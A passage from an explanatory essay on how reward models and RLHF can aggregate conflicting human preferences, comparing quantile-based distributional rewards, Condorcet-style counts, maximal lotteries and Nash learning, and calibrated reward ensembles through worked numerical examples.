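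Training would then make only the changes that raise the reward under every reward function. Suppose again that the base model writes A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%. Writing B instead of C raises both rewards, so the trained model would write A 90% of the time and B 10%. It could not shift any of C's share to A, because 49 of the 100 judgments rank C above A. Standard training with $\beta = 4$ gave A 40% and B 60%.

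Leaving the balance between A and B unchanged still favours A, because of the text the base model learned from. Nobody has judged that ratio to be good for nervous presenters. When $P^*$ does not rank two answers, the assistant could instead show both or ask whether the user wants advice or reassurance. That takes the user's time, so it makes most sense when conflicts are rare or the choice matters a lot.

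One careless click can also remove a ranking from $P^*$. A developer could require 95% agreement instead of unanimity, which would settle the 98 to 2 split that $P^*$ leaves open. The lower threshold can produce cycles, but if every judgment comes from a consistent ranking, a cycle must have at least 20 links. Each ranking contradicts at least one link in the cycle, and at most 5% of judgments contradict any given link, so the contradictions can't add up to 100% with fewer than 20 links.

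### Scores with a spread

The nearest tested method is *distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their version of the Borda theorem. Their model gives each answer a range of possible scores, to reflect how its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the scores of answer $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$, and the network learns both. The predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds an independent draw from $b$'s. When $a$ wins a comparison, the loss is therefore

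$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads each answer's probability over ten evenly spaced scores. More data need not shrink the spread, because it represents conflict between judgments and not a shortage of them.

A cautious developer can rank answers by a low quantile of their scores instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the value that an answer's score falls below only 1% of the time. Their example is a request for a Wikipedia-style article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than a refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal had the higher 1% quantile.

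They tested this in 2023 on HH-RLHF, which mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could use the question to predict which standard the annotator was using, because most questions in the harmlessness part are meant to provoke harmful answers. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

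| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

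The best cautious model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. Its helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which a model scores the annotator's choice higher, was two points lower. The improvement comes from ranking by the quantile, since the same model did worse than the standard one when ranked by its mean. However, the relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, and the test covered only the reward models, not an assistant trained on them.

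The spread can also reveal an unrecorded conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. With the normal distribution, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for a mixture of the two.

Ranking by a low quantile does not follow $P^*$, as the presentation example shows. With ten scores, an exact fit can give A the top score with probability 0.51 and the bottom score with probability 0.49, while B always gets the sixth score from the bottom and C the fifth. In every exact fit, B always outscores C and A beats B as often as it beats C, so A never scores between them. A therefore scores above both 51% of the time and below both 49% of the time. Any quantile below 49% ranks them B, C, A, and any quantile above 49% puts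 A first.

So where $P^*$ does not rank A, the cautious score puts it below a padded reply, even though a slight majority prefers A. The method treats disagreement as a sign of danger, which is reasonable when people disagree because one answer is harmful, as in the jailbreak test. But when they disagree about tone, it pushes the assistant towards answers that nobody minds. A developer could keep the quantile for topics where mistakes are serious, and elsewhere use the spread only to decide when to ask the user.

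### Counting contradicted judgments

To train on the swaps index, a developer would look for the scores that contradict the fewest judgments. If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the standard loss for each judgment is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, while the swaps index adds 1 if $\Delta$ is negative and 0 if it is positive.

Developers already use this count to evaluate reward models, because a model's accuracy on a set of comparisons is one minus the share of judgments it contradicts. In the presentation example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 202 of the 300 judgments, while the standard fit's ranking, B, A, C, agrees with 200. The standard fit therefore does not produce the most accurate ranking, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

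The count is hard to minimise, however. A small change in the scores usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the slope of the count is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient-based training can't use it to adjust the scores. Checking every ranking works only for short lists, because ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings and twenty have more than two billion billion.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the step with the smooth curve $\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$, which approaches the step as $\tau$ shrinks. They designed the method to rank game players and AI systems. On 865 sets of votes from a public archive, its rankings ordered on average between 0 and 4.3% of pairs differently from the best possible ranking. They also prove that no option scores higher than a Condorcet winner. An, Nakshbandi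 and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose the same curve as a loss for reward models, but have tested it only on synthetic data.

An and colleagues also propose a loss meant to reproduce the Copeland rule. When averaged over judgments, the loss weights each pair by the size of its majority. If the loss curve is steep, a ranking's average loss is, up to constants, the share of judgments it contradicts, so minimizing the loss also gives the swaps ranking. In the earlier cycle where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z narrowly beats X, this loss would give the ranking X, Y, Z, while the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie.

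The smooth count has no finite minimum in the presentation example, so the developer must limit the range of scores. With $\tau = 1$ and scores between 0 and 10, the best fit scores A at 10, B at about 7 and C at 0. If the range is smaller than about 5.3, A and B tie for first, because separating B from C then reduces the loss more than giving A its slight lead over B.

These scores no longer measure how many people prefer one answer to another. A scores 3 points higher than B, which under Bradley–Terry would mean a 95% win rate, but the actual split is 51 to 49. Training the language model on these scores with $\beta = 1$ would multiply its odds of giving A rather than B by about 20. The developer would need some other way to decide how strongly the scores should affect the model.

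A defender of the count could answer that the standard gaps are misleading too, since they put B ahead of A by 0.71 even though A beats B in direct comparisons. The exact count also keeps A first no matter how many padded replies are in the pool.

The smooth count also responds differently to judgments that the model gets badly wrong. If the model scores the rejected answer 5 points above the chosen one, the slope of the standard loss is 0.99, while the slope of the smooth count with $\tau = 1$ is less than 0.01. Under the smooth count, that judgment therefore has almost no effect on the fit. This limits the influence of careless clicks, but it can also leave a minority's judgments with little influence or keep training from correcting an early mistake.

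### Choosing a mixture of answers

When majorities form a cycle, any ranking has to overrule at least one of them. *Maximal lotteries*, a voting rule from the 1960s, avoid this by giving each option a probability instead of a rank. Define the margin of $a$ over $b$ as

$$M(a,b) = P(a,b) - P(b,a)$$

and call any set of probabilities over the options a lottery. To compare two lotteries, draw one option from each and take the average margin. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it.

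In the cycle of X, Y and Z, X beats Y by 64 to 36, Y beats Z by 64 to 36, and Z beats X by 55 to 45. The margins are 0.28, 0.28 and 0.10. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.28 | 42% |
| Y | 0.10 | 15% |
| Z | 0.28 | 42% |

The lottery breaks even against always choosing X. It gains when it draws Z and loses when it draws Y, for an average margin of $0.424 \times 0.10 - 0.152 \times 0.28 = 0$. It also breaks even against Y and against Z, so no mixture of the three can beat it.

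Adding an exact copy of Z would leave these probabilities unchanged, with Z and its copy sharing 42%. In the standard fit, the same copy moved first place from X to Y. But Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. The developer first trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer each. The language model then generates several answers to a question, and the preference model compares them. Answers that win more often get a higher reward, and the process repeats with the updated model. The goal is a model that no other model beats on average. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this target is a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent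 annotators choose at random.

Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the base model. The trained model $\pi$ must then be the best response to itself. Against a fixed opponent, the best response has the same exponential form as in reward training, with an answer's win rate in place of its reward:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta P(a,\pi)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $P(a,\pi)$ is the rate at which $a$ beats answers drawn from the trained model. This win rate is a Borda score computed against the model's own output, so padded replies affect other answers' scores only to the extent that the model still produces them.

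In the presentation example, with the same base model and $\beta = 4$, Nash learning gives A 90.4%, B 8.0% and C 1.6%, barely different from the base model. C's share is below the 2% needed to put B ahead, so A gains very slightly on B. With $\beta = 400$, the model writes A more than 99% of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a form of Nash learning on a small Gemma 2 model that had to name a favourite colour. Two fifths of their simulated voters ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the rest ranked them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red has the highest Borda score. After training on 2,048 simulated judgments, the RLHF model almost always answered red and the Nash model almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both answered blue. When the voters' preferences formed an even cycle, the Nash model gave each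 colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

The experiment confirms that the training can reach the outcomes the theory predicts. But it used only one question and three one-word answers, so it gives little evidence of how the method would handle long answers, where the preference model also has to generalise.

If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so minorities may get no share. Without a penalty, the 49 judges who want B would never get it. The penalty softens this by making the push towards A proportional to A's margin, which is small here. The method also has a welfare argument in its favour, since *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that no other method that learns from one comparison per person has a better worst-case guarantee for average utility.

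### Several rewards at once

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give minorities a share of the weight by training an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers $a$ and $b$, the total weight of the reward functions that score $a$ above $b$ equals the share of annotators who prefer $a$. In the presentation example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.51 to a reward function that ranks the replies A, B, C and 0.49 to one that ranks them B, C, A.

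A small ensemble can approximate the preferences of a large population. Suppose the developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and copy their rankings with equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $a$ to $b$, the expected squared error on that pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 rankings this is at most 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, and some set of 25 must do at least as well as the average random draw. Halpern and colleagues prove that the required ensemble size grows in proportion to one over the permitted squared error.

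But annotators never supply complete rankings of all possible answers, so the developer has to infer the rewards from vote shares. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single question with known win rates, so Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble one reward at a time. They fit the first reward to the observed vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, adjust all the weights and repeat.

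They trained ensembles of eight rewards on four datasets with several judgments per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new questions, ensembles of two to four rewards were already better calibrated than any single reward could be, and the gains tapered off at around six.

This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it treats a single reward as predicting that everyone picks the higher-scoring answer. In the presentation example, such predictions have an average squared error of at least 0.16, compared with about 0.03 for the win rates that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit predicts. The ensemble's main advantage is that each of its rewards can train a separate language model with a coherent point of view.

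The developer must still decide how to use these models. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers or merging them into one, letting the user choose a model, or picking a model at random according to its weight. Without a drift penalty, picking at random would give the presenter A 51% of the time and B 49%. Letting the presenter choose seems better here, since it also works for one person whose needs change with mood.

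One concern is that a calibrated ensemble reproduces whatever annotators prefer, including views that a developer has good reason not to promote. Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration may be wrong for highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They also prove that removing rewards that disagree with the population far more than necessary reduces calibration by only a limited amount.

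Calibration on pairs can also misrepresent people's first choices. In the earlier example with options F, G and H, every win rate is 50% in both groups, so an ensemble built from the second group's rankings is perfectly calibrated for the first. It would give G to people in the first group half the time, although none of them ranks G first.

The alternatives that use only pairwise comparisons give the following results for the presentation example, leaving aside any penalty for drift.

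| Method | How far it has got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial order from $P^*$ | Theory only | B above C, A unranked |
| Low quantile of a score distribution | Tested on reward models | B, C, A |
| Smooth count of contradicted judgments | Tested on rankings of players and on synthetic preferences | A, B, C if scores can vary widely |
| Nash learning | Tested on a language model with simulated voters | Always A |
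| Calibrated ensemble | Trained on four preference datasets | A with weight 0.51, B with weight 0.49 |

### Asking annotators for more

Asking people to choose from all three options would distinguish the groups in the F, G, H example, because nobody in the first group would pick G, while half of the second group would. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a result showing that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices are enough to determine essentially everything about how preferences vary across a population.

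Choices from larger menus also make two of the economists' criteria easier to use. Ruling out cycles in $P^*$ requires a choice from every menu. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, which is manageable, but ten form 1,013. The sequential solution requires only nine choices for ten options.

People may choose worse from menus with more answers. Someone faced with several long answers may take the shortest, like the annotator whose choices formed a cycle. Menus of three answers limit the burden, and a developer can check for this shortcut by testing whether length predicts choices from three answers more strongly than choices from two.

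Collecting two comparisons of the same pair from each annotator can help distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose everyone in one population values two answers equally. In another, half the people value the first answer 1 point more on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the other half value the second 1 point more. Each answer wins half its comparisons in both populations. If each person judges the pair twice, with independent errors, people in the divided population repeat their choice 61% of the time, compared with 50% in the indifferent one.

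If a developer knew who made each judgment, they could use a criterion that considers how benefits are spread as well as their average. One example is *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities together and so favours the answer with more even utilities when two answers have the same average. The developer would also have to fix a zero point for each person's utility, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. The developer could also apply $P^*$ to one person at a time, so that one annotator's preferences no longer cancel another's.

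Annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make their preferences look stronger than they are. The developer can avoid most of this by giving each annotator two different pairs. The results the survey describes don't depend on repeating a question, though they assume a particular model of how preferences vary.

Response times could help a developer who wants to maximise average utility, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. Response times might distinguish the previous section's two populations, which have the same win rates but different best replies. In the first population, the judges who pick B feel strongly and should decide faster than those who pick A, whereas in the second they hardly care and should decide more slowly than those who pick A.

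Reading time could easily obscure this signal, because a long reply takes longer to judge regardless of how strongly someone feels about it. But everyone who compares A with B reads the same two texts, so a developer can compare the response times of people who picked A and people who picked B, after adjusting for each person's usual reading speed.
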